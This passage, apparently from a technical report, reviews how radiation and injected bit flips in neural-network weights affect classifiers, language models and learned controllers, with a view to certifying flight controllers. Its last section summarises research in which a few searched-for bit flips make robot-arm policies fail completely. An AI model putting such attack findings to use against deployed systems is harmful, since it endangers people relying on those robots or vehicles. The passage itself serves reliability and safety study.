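The falls in this test are good evidence against relying on a feedback controller to correct its own errors. Engineers often expect it to do so because it sees the result of each command and can adjust the next one. Most of the critical errors began in the first half of a run, and the robots usually stumbled for a while before falling. The run's fixed length may explain part of this pattern, since a robot hit near the end has little time left to fall.

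The test can't show how many of the falls came from weight faults and how many came from transient computing faults, and the two need different protection. A weight fault would last for the rest of a run because the Coral keeps the weights in its own memory.

The samples are also small. Humanoid's 83% appears to be 29 of 35 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 92%. Hopper had too few errors to compare the outcomes. A simulated walker is easier to destabilize than an aircraft in cruise, so the share of dangerous errors could be much lower for a pitch controller.

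### What limits these tests

Many beam tests leave out the memory that would hold a large network's weights. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues narrowed the beam to two centimetres to avoid the K40's main memory. On the newer Tesla V100, the memory was too close to the processor to avoid, so they tested that chip only with error correction turned on. Their results therefore mostly cover errors in the processor, and engineers have to estimate the effect of weight faults in main memory separately.

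Manufacturers also keep much of the relevant information secret. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues published only relative error rates, to protect business-sensitive data, so nobody can use them to calculate failures per flight hour. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) also gives only relative rates, with wide error bars, from about 15 hours of beam time on a single K40. Google has not published the size of the Coral's transistors, so Coelho and colleagues had to infer it from other Google chips.

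Gabrisch, Steffens and colleagues (2024) exposed the Coral to 14 MeV neutrons, and *Proton evaluation of single event effects in the NVIDIA GPU Orin SoM* (2024) covers a module that includes a graphics processor. Still, *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a review, describes the radiation behaviour of commercial chips as often uncertain, dependent on the program they run, and not well enough understood for mission assurance. Many developers of the networks don't consider radiation at all. The word "radiation" doesn't appear in 29 of the 63 papers on machine learning for satellites that Lange and colleagues reviewed.

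More beam time would help, but not enough to show that a controller meets the limit on catastrophic failures. At 40,000 feet near the pole, the Coral running Half Cheetah would have about 0.00009 silent errors an hour, so at most 1 in 88,000 could be catastrophic if it is to meet the limit. By the rule of three, an applicant would have to observe about 260,000 silent errors without a catastrophe. At ChipIR, that chip has a silent error about every 33 seconds of computing, so the test would take about 100 days of continuous beam. With the simulator in the loop, it could take 500 days, because the chip is idle for up to 80% of the time while the simulator calculates the robot's next position.

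## Random bit flips injected into network weights

A beam test shows how often a chip's output is wrong, but usually not which bit caused the error. To find that out, researchers inject faults in software. A program loads a trained network, flips one or more bits in its weights, runs the network on a fixed set of test inputs, and compares the results with those of the undamaged network. It then restores the weights and tries another flip. The method needs only an ordinary computer, and researchers know exactly which bits caused each result.

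### One flip or many at once

Results depend heavily on the fault model, the rule for choosing what to flip. Many studies flip one random bit per trial to measure the share of flips that do harm. An engineer can multiply that share by the upset rate to estimate the rate of harmful flips. Other studies set a bit error rate and flip each bit with that probability, to imitate accumulated damage. Injectors can also imitate transient faults. For example, *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) covers faults in individual processor instructions.

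*Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes a test of OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, at a bit error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The model's main layers hold about 680 million bits, so each trial flipped roughly 200,000. During flight near the pole in quiet conditions, at 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ flips per bit per hour, an unprotected memory that was never reloaded would take nearly 70 years to accumulate that many flips. Bit error rates as high as the test's are more realistic for memory at reduced voltage than for radiation.

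Most of the 500 trials left the model close to normal, but in 26 of them its ability to predict text collapsed. The researchers replayed the flips from some of the collapsed trials one at a time and found single bits that could cause a collapse alone. If one such bit was behind every collapse, their number *k* follows from

1 − (1 − 3 × 10⁻⁴)^*k* = 26/500

which gives about 180 critical bits out of 680 million. Flipping one random bit at a time would take nearly 4 million trials on average to hit one, though a search program could look for them directly. The limit for catastrophic failures leaves room for only two such bits in an unprotected flight controller.

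### Cloud detection on satellites

Lange and colleagues trained and tested three U-Nets on finding clouds in satellite images, a task that spacecraft already perform. A U-Net is a network that assigns a class to every pixel. Its first half shrinks the image to a compact summary and its second half expands it again, while direct links called skip connections carry detail from the first half to the second.

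The team first tried two existing injection tools. One had no usable instructions for neural networks, and the other failed while converting the U-Net, so they edited the weights directly. They made 50 single flips in exponent bits, 50 in fraction bits and 50 in sign bits in each of the 44 layers, for a total of 19,800 flips across three networks. The tests took ten hours on a desktop computer, or less than two seconds per flip, because they ran each damaged network on only 50 images.

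The undamaged networks classified 91.1% of the pixels in those images correctly. Most flips made almost no difference. Flips in the exponent bits lowered accuracy most, especially in the first and last layers. Flips in the sign bit mattered only in the first layers, and much less than exponent flips did. Some flips in the fraction bits raised accuracy.

Real radiation would probably do less harm per flip than these results suggest. The experiment flipped the sign bit one time in three, whereas a particle that hits a 32-bit weight flips the sign bit one time in 32 and flips fraction bits far more often than the experiment did. But the experiment tested few severe cases. If the team picked exponent bits at random, only about six flips per layer in each network hit the highest exponent bit.

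Lange and colleagues contrast their results with a 2022 study by Haser and Förstner, in which 700 flips reduced a network that reads handwritten digits to the accuracy of a coin toss. Space engineers they consulted thought that much damage was unlikely even in orbit. Haser and Förstner also found that late layers were more sensitive than early ones, whereas the U-Nets were sensitive at both ends. Skip connections may explain the difference, because they carry an early error almost directly to the output.

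### Flips that complete the exponent

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues examined why a few flips are so destructive. They made 155,000 single-bit flips in a 31-million-parameter U-Net that sorts the pixels of road scenes into six classes, and counted how many pixels changed class in ten test images. After a first round covering all 32 bits, they concentrated on the sign, the exponent and the top three fraction bits.

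The 32-bit format reserves an exponent of eight ones for infinity, if the fraction is zero, and NaN ("not a number"), if it isn't. Any number from 1 up to but not including 2 has the exponent 01111111, so flipping the first exponent bit turns 1.0 into infinity and 1.5 into NaN. Every sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN, so the error spreads through all the layers that follow, and the U-Net's output is completely wrong.

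Few ordinary weights are as large as 1. But the U-Net also uses batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values using a mean and variance recorded during training, then multiplies them by a learned factor called gamma. The gammas were the most sensitive parameters in the network, and most lay between 0.1 and 2. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns even a gamma of 0.1 into about 3.4 × 10³⁷. The layer also divides by the square root of the variance, which is usually well below 1, so the result can overflow to infinity.

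Flipping a lower exponent bit can cause a milder version of this. One bias in the last layer of a smaller version of the network was 0.1066, with the exponent 01111011. Flipping the second 0 gives 01111111, which multiplies the bias by 16, to about 1.7. Some biases near 0.00002 were also one flip away from a value between 1 and 2, about 65,000 times larger. These flips caused a clear peak in errors in a layer whose normal values were small, but not in another layer with larger values, because the corrupted bias has to be large compared with the numbers added to it.

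The sign of a bias also matters, because a very large negative bias usually only switches a unit off. Among the more sensitive layers, the share of positive biases ranged from 9% to 94%, and the error rate increased with that share.

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues could predict the damage from bit flips in the last layer's biases without injecting any. Each class has one bias there. If a flip makes a positive bias enormous, every pixel is assigned to that class, and if it makes a negative bias enormous, no pixel is. From the frequency of each class, they calculated that such a flip would change 37% of the pixels on average, and when they injected flips, 34% changed. The effect of flips in a pitch controller's output biases should be just as predictable, since a huge bias would drive the elevator command to its limit. For most other parameters, the damage can't be predicted this way.

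Weights in the first half of the network were more sensitive to bit flips than those in the second half. The middle layers contributed so little to the output that usually only infinities and NaNs there caused any harm.

The sample of 1,550 flips per group of parameters comes from a standard formula. For a margin of error *e* and a cautious assumption that half of all flips cause errors,

n ≈ 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / e²

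A margin of 2.5 percentage points requires about 1,540 flips. That margin is easily fine enough for ranking layers but far too coarse for certifying the small controller, in which at most 1 flip in 80,000 may be catastrophic.

### Floating-point and integer weights

When Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues repeated the experiment with 8-bit integer weights, flips in the weights now had little effect except in the first layer. The biases, which remained 32-bit integers, were still vulnerable. Flips below bit 9 had no effect, but flips above bit 16 often caused large errors, because most biases in the important layers were smaller than about 2¹⁷. Flips in the high bits of the last layer's biases changed 38% of the pixels, about as many as in the floating-point network, and flips of their sign bits changed 88%. The team did not flip bits in the scale factors.

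Language models often use 16-bit numbers, either float16, with five exponent bits, or bfloat16, with eight. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, rank the formats by how well a model recovers from a flip. Quantised integers come first, then float16, float32 and bfloat16. The largest errors that a single flip can cause fit this order:

| Format | Weight of 0.05 after its worst flip | Share of flips that hit this bit |
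|---|---|---|
| INT8 | −0.45 | 1 in 8 |
| float16 | about 3,300 | 1 in 16 |
| float32 | about 1.7 × 10³⁷ | 1 in 32 |
| bfloat16 | about 1.7 × 10³⁷ | 1 in 16 |

A random bit flip is twice as likely to hit the most damaging bit of a weight in bfloat16 as in float32, which probably explains why bfloat16 comes last. But the same network has half as many bits in bfloat16, so radiation would hit these bits equally often per flight hour in both formats.

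Huang and colleagues also measured the effect of each bit position in float16 by flipping bits in intermediate values of Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft language model. The model normally answers 84% of the yes-or-no questions in the BoolQ test correctly. Flipping the highest exponent bit lowered this to 62.8%, a loss of about 21 points. One random flip in 16 hits that bit, so that bit alone should lower accuracy by an average of 21/16, or 1.3 points. The measured average loss from random flips was also 1.3 points, so this bit position accounts for nearly all the damage.

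### Random faults in language models

Language models are the largest networks that researchers have tested with random bit flips, and some robot controllers are now built on them. In *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, Chen, Tan and colleagues consider these models particularly vulnerable on old or cheap hardware, which often lacks error correction.

Huang and colleagues injected single bit flips into three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters and measured their accuracy on 13 tasks. Average accuracy fell by at most about 5 percentage points. In programming tasks, flips in intermediate values while the model processed the prompt lowered average accuracy from 42.4% to 40.2%, while flips in weights lowered it to 38.2%. This would be expected if a weight fault affects every later word and a transient fault often does not.

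Averaged over the 13 tasks, two flips in the same weight lowered Phi's accuracy by 3.6 points, more than twice the 1.6 points lost to a single flip. Huang and colleagues call the difference slight, but common error-correcting codes can correct one flip and not two, so the double-flip result matters more for protected memory.

*Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) found that performance deteriorated more on tasks that require complex reasoning.

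### A few weights with outsized influence

Some language models depend heavily on a few weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-7B to zero. The model's average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from 70% to 35%, and it wrote gibberish. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights lowered accuracy by less than one point. The models they examined had between one and six of these "super weights". In Llama-7B, the super weight creates one very large intermediate value, which skip connections carry through the rest of the network.

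Some bit flips bring a weight close to zero. For a float16 weight with a magnitude between about 0.008 and 2, flipping the second-highest exponent bit divides the value by 256. This hardly matters for most weights, but in a super weight it would be almost the same as removal. A test that checks only for flips that make weights enormous would miss it.

A random particle has about a one-in-7-billion chance of hitting the super weight in Llama-7B. But even one such weight could put an unprotected aircraft controller over the limit of two critical bits. If flipping any bit of an 8-bit weight were catastrophic, that weight alone would have eight critical bits.

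Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, removed super weights at the published positions in five models and confirmed that the models collapse without them. In five other models, they removed the largest weights instead and saw no measurable effect, though those models may still have super weights elsewhere. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to which weights are critical.

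Yu and colleagues find super weights by running one input through the model and looking for a spike in the values that enter and leave certain layers. Subramanian and colleagues checked 1,000 text samples in one model, and the same nine weights produced the largest spikes every time. Engineers could use this method to list some of the critical weights in a large model. For a controller with 5,000 weights, they could instead remove each weight in turn.

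The same concentration can occur in larger units. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few for each input. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal.

### Does a larger network tolerate more?

A larger network usually tolerates a single flip better, but it also has more bits that can flip. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues removed 99% of their U-Net's parameters with almost no loss of accuracy, but the smaller network made more errors per flip. Most of the removed parameters had little effect, so flips in them had been harmless. The critical parameters remained, and the team calculated that flipping the highest exponent bit of a last-layer bias, for example, still changed about 37% of the pixels.

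In quiet polar flight, the full network with 8-bit weights would have a flip about every eight hours, and the smaller one about every 800 hours. The smaller network is therefore safer overall unless each of its flips is more than 100 times as likely to do harm.

Huang and colleagues compared Phi-3.5-mini with a mixture-of-experts model from the same family that has 11 times as many parameters. On ARC, a set of science questions, a bit flip in a weight while the model processed the prompt lowered accuracy by 0.7 points in the larger model and 1.4 in the smaller one. Only 20% to 30% of the larger model's experts were active, and flips in the others had no effect. But with 11 times as many flips in the same period, the larger model would still lose about five times as much accuracy as the smaller one.

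Studies can reach different conclusions about whether size helps depending on whether they measure harm per flip or per hour. An aircraft engineer needs the hourly rate. Comparisons that remove parameters or split a network into experts don't fully isolate the effect of size, because these changes also alter the network's structure.

### Why networks absorb most flips

Redundancy is one reason a network can tolerate random bit flips in its weights. Many units respond to similar features of the input, so losing one changes the sums in the next layer only slightly. Many weights are also multiplied by zero at any given moment.

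Saturating activation functions limit how far an error can grow. The hyperbolic tangent, a common choice in small controllers, keeps a unit's output between −1 and 1, so a corrupted weight can shift that output by at most 2, however large the weight becomes. If the activation function has no upper limit, a single huge weight can give a unit a huge output, which is then passed to every unit connected to it in the next layer. In a convolutional network, the same weight is applied at every position in the image, so one flip can corrupt a whole feature map.

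Normalisation can limit an error or amplify it. Batch normalisation uses fixed numbers from training, so a huge value stays huge or grows. Most language models instead use a form of layer normalisation, which recalculates the scale for each input. In its basic form,

normalised value = (value − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose one of 3,072 values becomes enormous while the others stay near zero. Unless the calculation overflows, normalisation reduces the enormous value to about 55, however large it was. The others all become about −0.02, losing almost all the information they carried. This kind of normalisation stops an error from growing, but it can't restore the lost information.

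Later layers can correct smaller errors. When Huang and colleagues injected flips into intermediate values in Phi's 32 blocks of layers, accuracy on ARC was 81.3% to 82.2% for the first 29 blocks and 80.2% to 80.4% for the last three, where few layers remain to correct the error. Within a block, flips did the most harm in the layer that compresses many values into fewer, which concentrates the error. Super weights also sit in layers of this type, but mostly near the start of the model, so the early blocks aren't necessarily safe.

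### What averages and fixed test sets hide

An average accuracy loss of one point could mean that every flip does slight damage or that one flip in a hundred wipes out the accuracy. The second case is much worse for a controller. Most of the studies report averages, which can be misleading. In the Phi results on BoolQ, one bit position caused almost the entire loss.

Accuracy can also hide damage within a single run. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the super weights from OLMo-7B, another language model, its accuracy on an easier version of ARC fell only from 73% to 61%. But its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose from 9.6 to about 42,000. Even a badly damaged model can rank the right answer highest in many multiple-choice questions. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Models* (2025), a summary of the study by Sun and colleagues, similarly contrasts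 accuracy figures with a close reading of the generated text.

A network that performs badly before any bits are flipped can appear tolerant because it has little accuracy to lose. Huang and colleagues found little measurable effect on some multilingual tests, where the undamaged models scored close to chance. Small test sets can also make a network appear tolerant. Ten or 50 images can't cover rare conditions, and a damaged weight that is inactive for every test image will appear harmless.

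Most of these tests also treat each input separately, so a wrong output has no effect on the next input. Text generation is a little closer to control, because each new word becomes part of the model's next input. Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at each of several positions in the answer to one maths problem. Accuracy stayed near 100% for most positions, but faults at two of them lowered it by up to 10 percentage points. A controller's errors also change its next sensor readings, and no fixed test set may contain the new readings.

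## Random faults injected into controllers in closed loop

In a closed-loop test, the controller's output affects its next input. Researchers connect the network to a simulator, flip bits in the network's weights or arithmetic, and let the simulated vehicle move. A wrong command can then lead to a crash, or the controller can correct it at the next step.

### What feedback can correct

Suppose a controller measures an aircraft's pitch error ten times a second. Before the next measurement, it moves the nose back by the error times a gain *k*, so

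next error = (1 − *k*) × error

With a gain of 0.2, each step removes a fifth of the error. If a transient computing fault causes one bad command that leaves the nose 1 degree too high, the error falls below 0.1 degrees after 11 steps, or just over a second.

A weight fault can change the gain *k*. The error still shrinks as long as *k* is between 0 and 2. In the 32-bit format, 0.2 is 1.6 × 2⁻³, and single bit flips change it as follows.

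| Flipped bit | New gain | Error multiplied each step by | What happens to a 1-degree error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.8 | Below 0.1 degrees in 1.1 seconds |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.1375 | 0.8625 | Below 0.1 degrees in 1.6 seconds |
| Exponent bit worth 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Below 0.1 degrees in 0.2 seconds |
| Exponent bit worth 4 | 0.0125 | 0.9875 | Below 0.1 degrees in 18 seconds |
| Exponent bit worth 8 | 0.0008 | 0.9992 | Below 0.1 degrees in 5 minutes |
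| Sign bit | −0.2 | 1.2 | Above 10 degrees in 1.3 seconds |
| Highest exponent bit | 7 × 10³⁷ | −7 × 10³⁷ | Elevator swings between its limits |

Of the 32 possible flips, 25 hardly matter, five nearly remove the feedback, and two make the loop unstable.

The five faults that weaken the feedback do no harm in still air, because there is no error to correct. But if a steady disturbance pushes the nose up by *d* degrees per step, the error settles at *d*/*k*, where *k* is the gain. With a push of 0.1 degrees per step, the error settles at 0.5 degrees for the fault-free controller, which has a gain of 0.2, and at 8 degrees for one with a gain of 0.0125.

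A weight fault can also add a constant bias to the command, which acts like a steady push. Feedback limits the error only in the quantity it measures. If it holds an airliner's pitch error at half a degree, the aircraft still flies half a degree too steeply and, at 230 metres per second, climbs an extra 2 metres every second. After ten minutes it is about 1,200 metres too high, unless another loop measures altitude and corrects it.

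The example assumes that the aircraft responds at once, which makes it easier to stabilise. If every command took effect one step late, the gain would have to stay below 1 instead of 2. A network has no single gain, but for small deviations from one flight state, its commands change roughly in proportion to its inputs, so a damaged weight slightly changes the gains and adds a bias. The gains vary with speed and altitude, so the same flip could be harmless in cruise and destabilise the aircraft on approach.

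The form of the command also affects how well a controller tolerates faults. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) describes tests of robot arms with calibration faults instead of bit flips. X-VLA, a robot policy that commands absolute positions, succeeded in 96.8% of tasks with these faults and 97.6% without. This is probably because an absolute target lets the arm correct the remaining error at each step, while errors in commanded increments can add up. With another policy, adding 2 centimetres of noise to the low-level controller's position estimate cut success from 96% to 47%, because feedback can't correct an error in its own measurement.

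### Learned navigation under faults

Three measures are common in closed-loop studies. The success rate is the share of trials in which the vehicle completes its task. Safe flight distance is the average distance a drone covers before it hits something. The number of steps to finish shows whether a vehicle took a long detour to reach its goal.

*Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) used the first two. Its first test was Grid World, a simple task in which an agent moves one cell at a time towards a goal and must avoid obstacles. The agent chose its moves using either a table of scores or a small neural network, both with 8-bit values.

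A bit flip that affected only one step made almost no difference to the success rate, because later moves made up for the wrong one. A flip that stayed in memory for the whole run did far more harm. This is good evidence that tests of transient faults can't replace tests of weight faults, even when the same bits flip.

Each experiment had 1,000 trials, which the team says gives a margin of error of 1%. The margin is that small only for success rates above about 97% or below about 3%. At a success rate of 50%, it is about 3 percentage points.

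The researchers also simulated memory cells stuck at 0 or at 1. The network's weights contained about seven times as many 0 bits as 1 bits, so a bit stuck at 1 was more often wrong. It also tended to turn a small weight into a large one. Training still worked with up to 0.7% of the bits stuck at 0, but it failed noticeably with 0.2% stuck at 1.

Random flips early in training did little harm and occasionally improved the result, perhaps because the noise made the agent explore more. Late flips did more damage because the agent had less time to relearn. These findings matter mostly for vehicles that keep learning in service. If engineers freeze the weights before approval, they can test the finished network regardless of what happened during training.

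In the second task, a simulated drone flew through realistic indoor spaces, using the image from its front camera to choose one of 25 actions. It had no destination and only had to avoid collisions for as long as possible. Safe flight distance fell as the bit error rate rose, with little difference between the two buildings tested.

Flips in the weights shortened flights more than transient flips in intermediate values. The input image was fairly resistant to flips, since the next frame replaces it and neighbouring pixels carry similar information. Stuck bits in the memory for intermediate values ended the flights quickly because they corrupted every decision.

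The last layer, which directly determines the drone's action, was the most vulnerable. Wan and colleagues suggest that the first two layers did better because pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, discarded many errors. But pooling would pass on an error that makes a value larger. The U-Nets described earlier were most sensitive in their first layers or at both ends, so engineers can't assume that the same layer is always the weakest.

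The number format also mattered. The team compared three 16-bit formats that split their bits differently between the whole-number and fractional parts. The highest whole-number bit was worth 8 in the best format and 512 in the worst. Both formats could represent the trained weights well enough, so the extra range only made errors larger.

For a trained network, the researchers proposed recording the range of weights in each layer, extending it by 10% at both ends, and skipping any calculation that uses a value outside it. This doubled the success rate in Grid World under faults and lengthened drone flights by 39%, while adding less than 3% to the running time. However, a range check would miss the sign flip in the pitch example if −0.2 is within that layer's range.

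In one experiment, the agent tried more random moves during training after a sudden drop in its score. This made almost all random bit flips in the first 800 rounds harmless, but reduced the damage from stuck bits by only 10%.

### Drones that share what they learn

In federated learning, several vehicles train their own copies of a network, and a server averages the copies' weights. In *FRL-FI*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiments with 12 Grid World agents and, in most drone tests, four drones. A fault in one drone had a limited effect because the averaging diluted it. A fault in the server was worse because every drone received the damaged weights.

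The same would be true of any fleet that loads its weights from one source. Fault-tree calculations multiply failure rates only when failures are independent, and aircraft with the same corrupted weight don't fail independently.

As a remedy, the team regularly saved the server's weights and restored the saved copy when the drones' scores dropped. After training, a range check multiplied the success rate under faults by 3.3 in Grid World and the flight distance by 1.4. The team estimated that tripling the computer hardware instead would add enough weight and power use to shorten the safe flight distance by 9.3% for the simulator's standard drone and by 87.8% for the DJI Spark, a small consumer drone. These estimates come from a performance model, but they show why methods from airliners may not suit small drones.

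### A language-model planner with a learned controller

The most detailed recent study is *CREATE*, by Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026), who wanted to make robot batteries last longer by lowering the processor's voltage. At low voltage, signals take longer to pass through the arithmetic circuits, so some results are not ready in time and the chip uses wrong bits. The highest bits usually fail first because they depend on the longest carry chains.

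The main test system was JARVIS-1, which plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. Its planner, a language model with 7.9 billion parameters, divides a task such as making a stone pickaxe into subtasks. A controller with 61 million parameters then chooses each action based on the screen image. If a subtask is unfinished after 600 steps, the planner makes a new plan. The task counts as a failure if it is unfinished after 12,000 steps.

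Both networks used 8-bit numbers. Xie and colleagues flipped random bits in the results of the networks' matrix multiplications and ran at least 100 trials per setting. They reported the success rate and the average number of steps in successful trials. The step average leaves out failed trials, so it can understate the damage.

The planner's success rate dropped sharply when about one bit in 50 million was wrong. The controller tolerated an error rate about 5,000 times higher, with its success rate falling noticeably at about one in 10,000. The paper's introduction describes both as robust up to about one in 10 million, but the planner's limit is lower in the detailed results.

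Size explains part of the difference, because the planner does about 50 times as much arithmetic for one plan as the controller does for one step. But over a task of 1,000 steps, the controller does nearly 20 times as much as the planner does for one plan, so it probably encountered more errors in total, yet it tolerated them better.

One reason is that the controller receives a new screen image before every action, so it can correct a wrong move. The planner may run only once before hundreds of actions, so a nonsensical instruction can misdirect all of them.

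The other reason is that the planner, like other large language models, produces a few intermediate values much larger than the rest. An error in a layer with these outliers can distort all the values at the next normalisation. In one example, a single error moved the average of the planner's values from 5.36 to 9.93, while an error in the controller moved the standard deviation of its values only from 7.05 to 7.21. The comparison is loose because these are different statistics, but the planner's layers that feed into normalisation were also clearly more sensitive than its other layers, whereas the controller's layers differed little in sensitivity.

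Xie and colleagues then tested this explanation by spreading the outliers over many values. They multiplied some of the planner's weights by a Hadamard matrix, which in its smallest form turns the pair (*a*, *b*) into

((*a* + *b*)/√2, (*a* − *b*)/√2)

For example, the pair (10, 0) becomes about (7.07, 7.07). Other weights later reverse the change, so the fault-free output stays the same. With one bit in 50,000 wrong, the change raised the success rate by 43 percentage points for a wooden pickaxe and 40 for a stone one. This is strong evidence that outliers contribute to the failures, because the planner's task and fault-free answers were the same as before.

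A simpler remedy sets any result of a matrix multiplication to zero if it exceeds the largest valid value. With one wrong bit in 100,000, the unprotected planner failed every task, but with this check it succeeded in 85% of wooden-pickaxe tasks and 83% of stone-pickaxe tasks. With both remedies, the system still made a stone pickaxe in about 86% of trials when one bit in 100 was wrong.

The controller's tolerance for bit errors depended on what it was doing. Success at mining logs and stone dropped sharply above one wrong bit in 10,000, while success at catching chickens or collecting wool declined gradually. In the log task, errors while searching for a tree mostly sent the agent slightly off course, but errors while chopping could prevent it from finishing, because chopping needs a precise series of strikes.

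The researchers used this to save more energy. They trained a small network to predict how evenly the controller's scores would be spread over the possible actions, and lowered the voltage when no action stood out. Together with the two error remedies, this cut computing energy by an average of 40.6% without lowering the success rate. Lowering the voltage when the controller is unsure would be risky on an aircraft, because it can be unsure of its next command when an error would be most dangerous.

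The controller's good result does not apply to weight faults, because Xie and colleagues assumed that error correction protects the memory and that the chip reads all its data correctly. Their errors therefore affected only the arithmetic and changed from one step to the next. In their chip design, the controller's weights stay in on-chip memory during use, so a flip that error correction missed would last until the weights were reloaded. The Grid World results suggest that the controller would tolerate far fewer such faults.

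### Driving, robot arms and spacecraft

In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied weight faults in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, which they connected to the driving simulator CARLA. The car began each one-minute run at 35 miles per hour, 50 metres behind another vehicle, and encountered a curve or a vehicle that slowed, stopped or cut in.

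When the researchers flipped two randomly chosen weight bits, the car drove almost as well as it did without faults. It had no accidents, left its lane in 1% of runs, the same as without faults, and followed too closely in 0.5% of runs, compared with none without faults. Flips that the researchers had searched for caused accidents in most runs.

The random result is encouraging but covers only a narrow set of faults. All the random flips were in sign bits, so no weight became enormous. The study uses double flips to represent faults that get past error correction, but two randomly chosen weights are almost never in the same memory word, so error-correcting memory would have repaired both flips. Zhao and colleagues don't give the number of random runs, though a rate of 0.5% implies about 200 or more. With no accidents in 200 runs, the true accident rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

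A repair can also come too late. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) describes simulated robots with one joint locked for a set number of steps. The longer the joint stayed locked, the less often the robot completed its task after the joint was released, because it had moved too far from the situations its network could handle. This was a mechanical fault, but a damaged weight could also take a vehicle into situations its network can't handle. A system that reloads weights every minute may therefore restore the network too late to save the vehicle.

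There is much less evidence about learned controllers for flight and attitude. *Memristor-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (Rudge, Dold and colleagues, 2025) simulated a network that steers a spacecraft between orbits, with its weights stored as electrical resistances. The network was very sensitive to faulty memory devices and to drift in the stored values. But the paper reported the average error in the network's thrust commands, which doesn't show whether the spacecraft would have corrected its course or missed its target.

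*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (2025) reports tens of closed-loop experiments with learned controllers connected to ground models of a satellite's computer and attitude-control system. The controllers coped well with the delays of real hardware. Engineers could use the same equipment to test weight faults by flipping a bit in the computer's memory and checking whether the simulated satellite still turns to its target.

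### From simulators to aircraft

In Grid World and Minecraft, an agent that takes a wrong step can usually step back, and JARVIS-1 has thousands of steps in which to try again. An aircraft, however, has momentum, and near the ground it has little time to recover. In the neutron-beam tests, silent errors usually made two of the simulated walking robots stop early. These robots could lose their balance, which may explain much of the difference from Minecraft, although the beam could also corrupt many values at once.

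Error rates in these studies are also far higher than radiation would cause. *BERRY* (2023), which trains drone policies to tolerate low-voltage errors, includes tests with 0.025% of bits wrong. Unprotected memory would take about 57 years of quiet polar flight without a reload to accumulate that many errors.

A high error rate could still be useful because it tests many flips at once. At one flip in 1,000 bits, the small controller would have 160 flips in each trial, so about 1,500 trials would cover the 240,000 flips needed to check it against the catastrophic limit. But this would work only if the controller survived all 160 flips together and never failed for any other reason. JARVIS-1 fails to make a wooden pickaxe in about 10% of trials even at an error rate of one bit in 10 million, which has no visible effect on its controller, so a failure caused by a rare dangerous flip would be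 indistinguishable from its ordinary failures.

With 100 trials and a 90% success rate, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, slightly more than the 3 to 5 that Xie and colleagues state. This is precise enough to show that a controller tolerates faults better than a planner, but not to certify either.

Short runs can also miss slow failures. In the driving tests, the faults began 20 to 40 seconds into a one-minute run, which left at most 40 seconds to observe their effects. The airliner with a half-degree pitch bias would have climbed only 80 metres in that time.

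## Searching for the most damaging flips, and proving bounds on damage

Random tests measure typical damage well, but they can miss rare, severe faults. An unprotected flight controller reaches the limit for catastrophic failures if it has just two bits that would each cause a catastrophe when flipped. In the large controller, which has 56 billion bits, a million random flips would have only a 0.004% chance of hitting either one.

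Researchers search for damaging bit flips and also try to prove limits on the damage that flips can do. A search program picks out the flips likely to do the most damage and tests them. Any damaging flip it finds is a real danger, but if it finds none, a better search might still succeed. A formal proof shows that no flip of a given kind can push the output past a stated limit. If an attempt at such a proof fails, the network may still be safe.

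### Robot policies that fail after a few selected flips

In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for damaging flips in networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The models have roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers stored the weights as 8-bit integers and flipped bits only in those integers, not in the scale factors.

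The models produce movements in three ways. A direct policy computes the numbers for a movement in one pass. A token policy chooses each number from 256 levels, much as a language model chooses a word. A flow-matching policy starts with random numbers and refines them into a movement over several steps.

The main tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of robot-arm tasks. OpenVLA is a token policy, and π0 and π0.5 are flow-matching policies.

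| Policy and task set | Success without faults | Success with selected flips | Success with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 88% | 0% with 3 | 80% with 300 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 80% | 0% with 5 | Not reported |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 83% | 0% with 2 | Not reported |
| OpenVLA, Long | 50% | 0% with 1 | Not reported |
| π0, Spatial | 70% | 0% with about 100 | About the same as without faults, with 300 |
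| π0, Object | 87% | 3% with 100 | 70% with 100 |
| π0.5, Spatial | 93% | 0% with 300 | 97% with 300 |

The direct policy was at least as fragile as the token policy, since one selected flip in the part that produces its commands reduced its success rate to 0%. Gao and colleagues therefore put the number of flips needed at 1 to 5 for direct and token policies and about 100 to 300 for flow-matching ones. Each percentage comes from 30 to 50 trials, so the true success rate behind a result of 0% could be as high as 12% with 30 trials or 7% with 50.

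The number of flips needed also depends on how good the search is. With a different search, π0 failed completely only after about 1,000 flips, instead of about 100. A better search might cause the same failure with fewer than 100, so the figures for flow-matching policies aren't safety margins.

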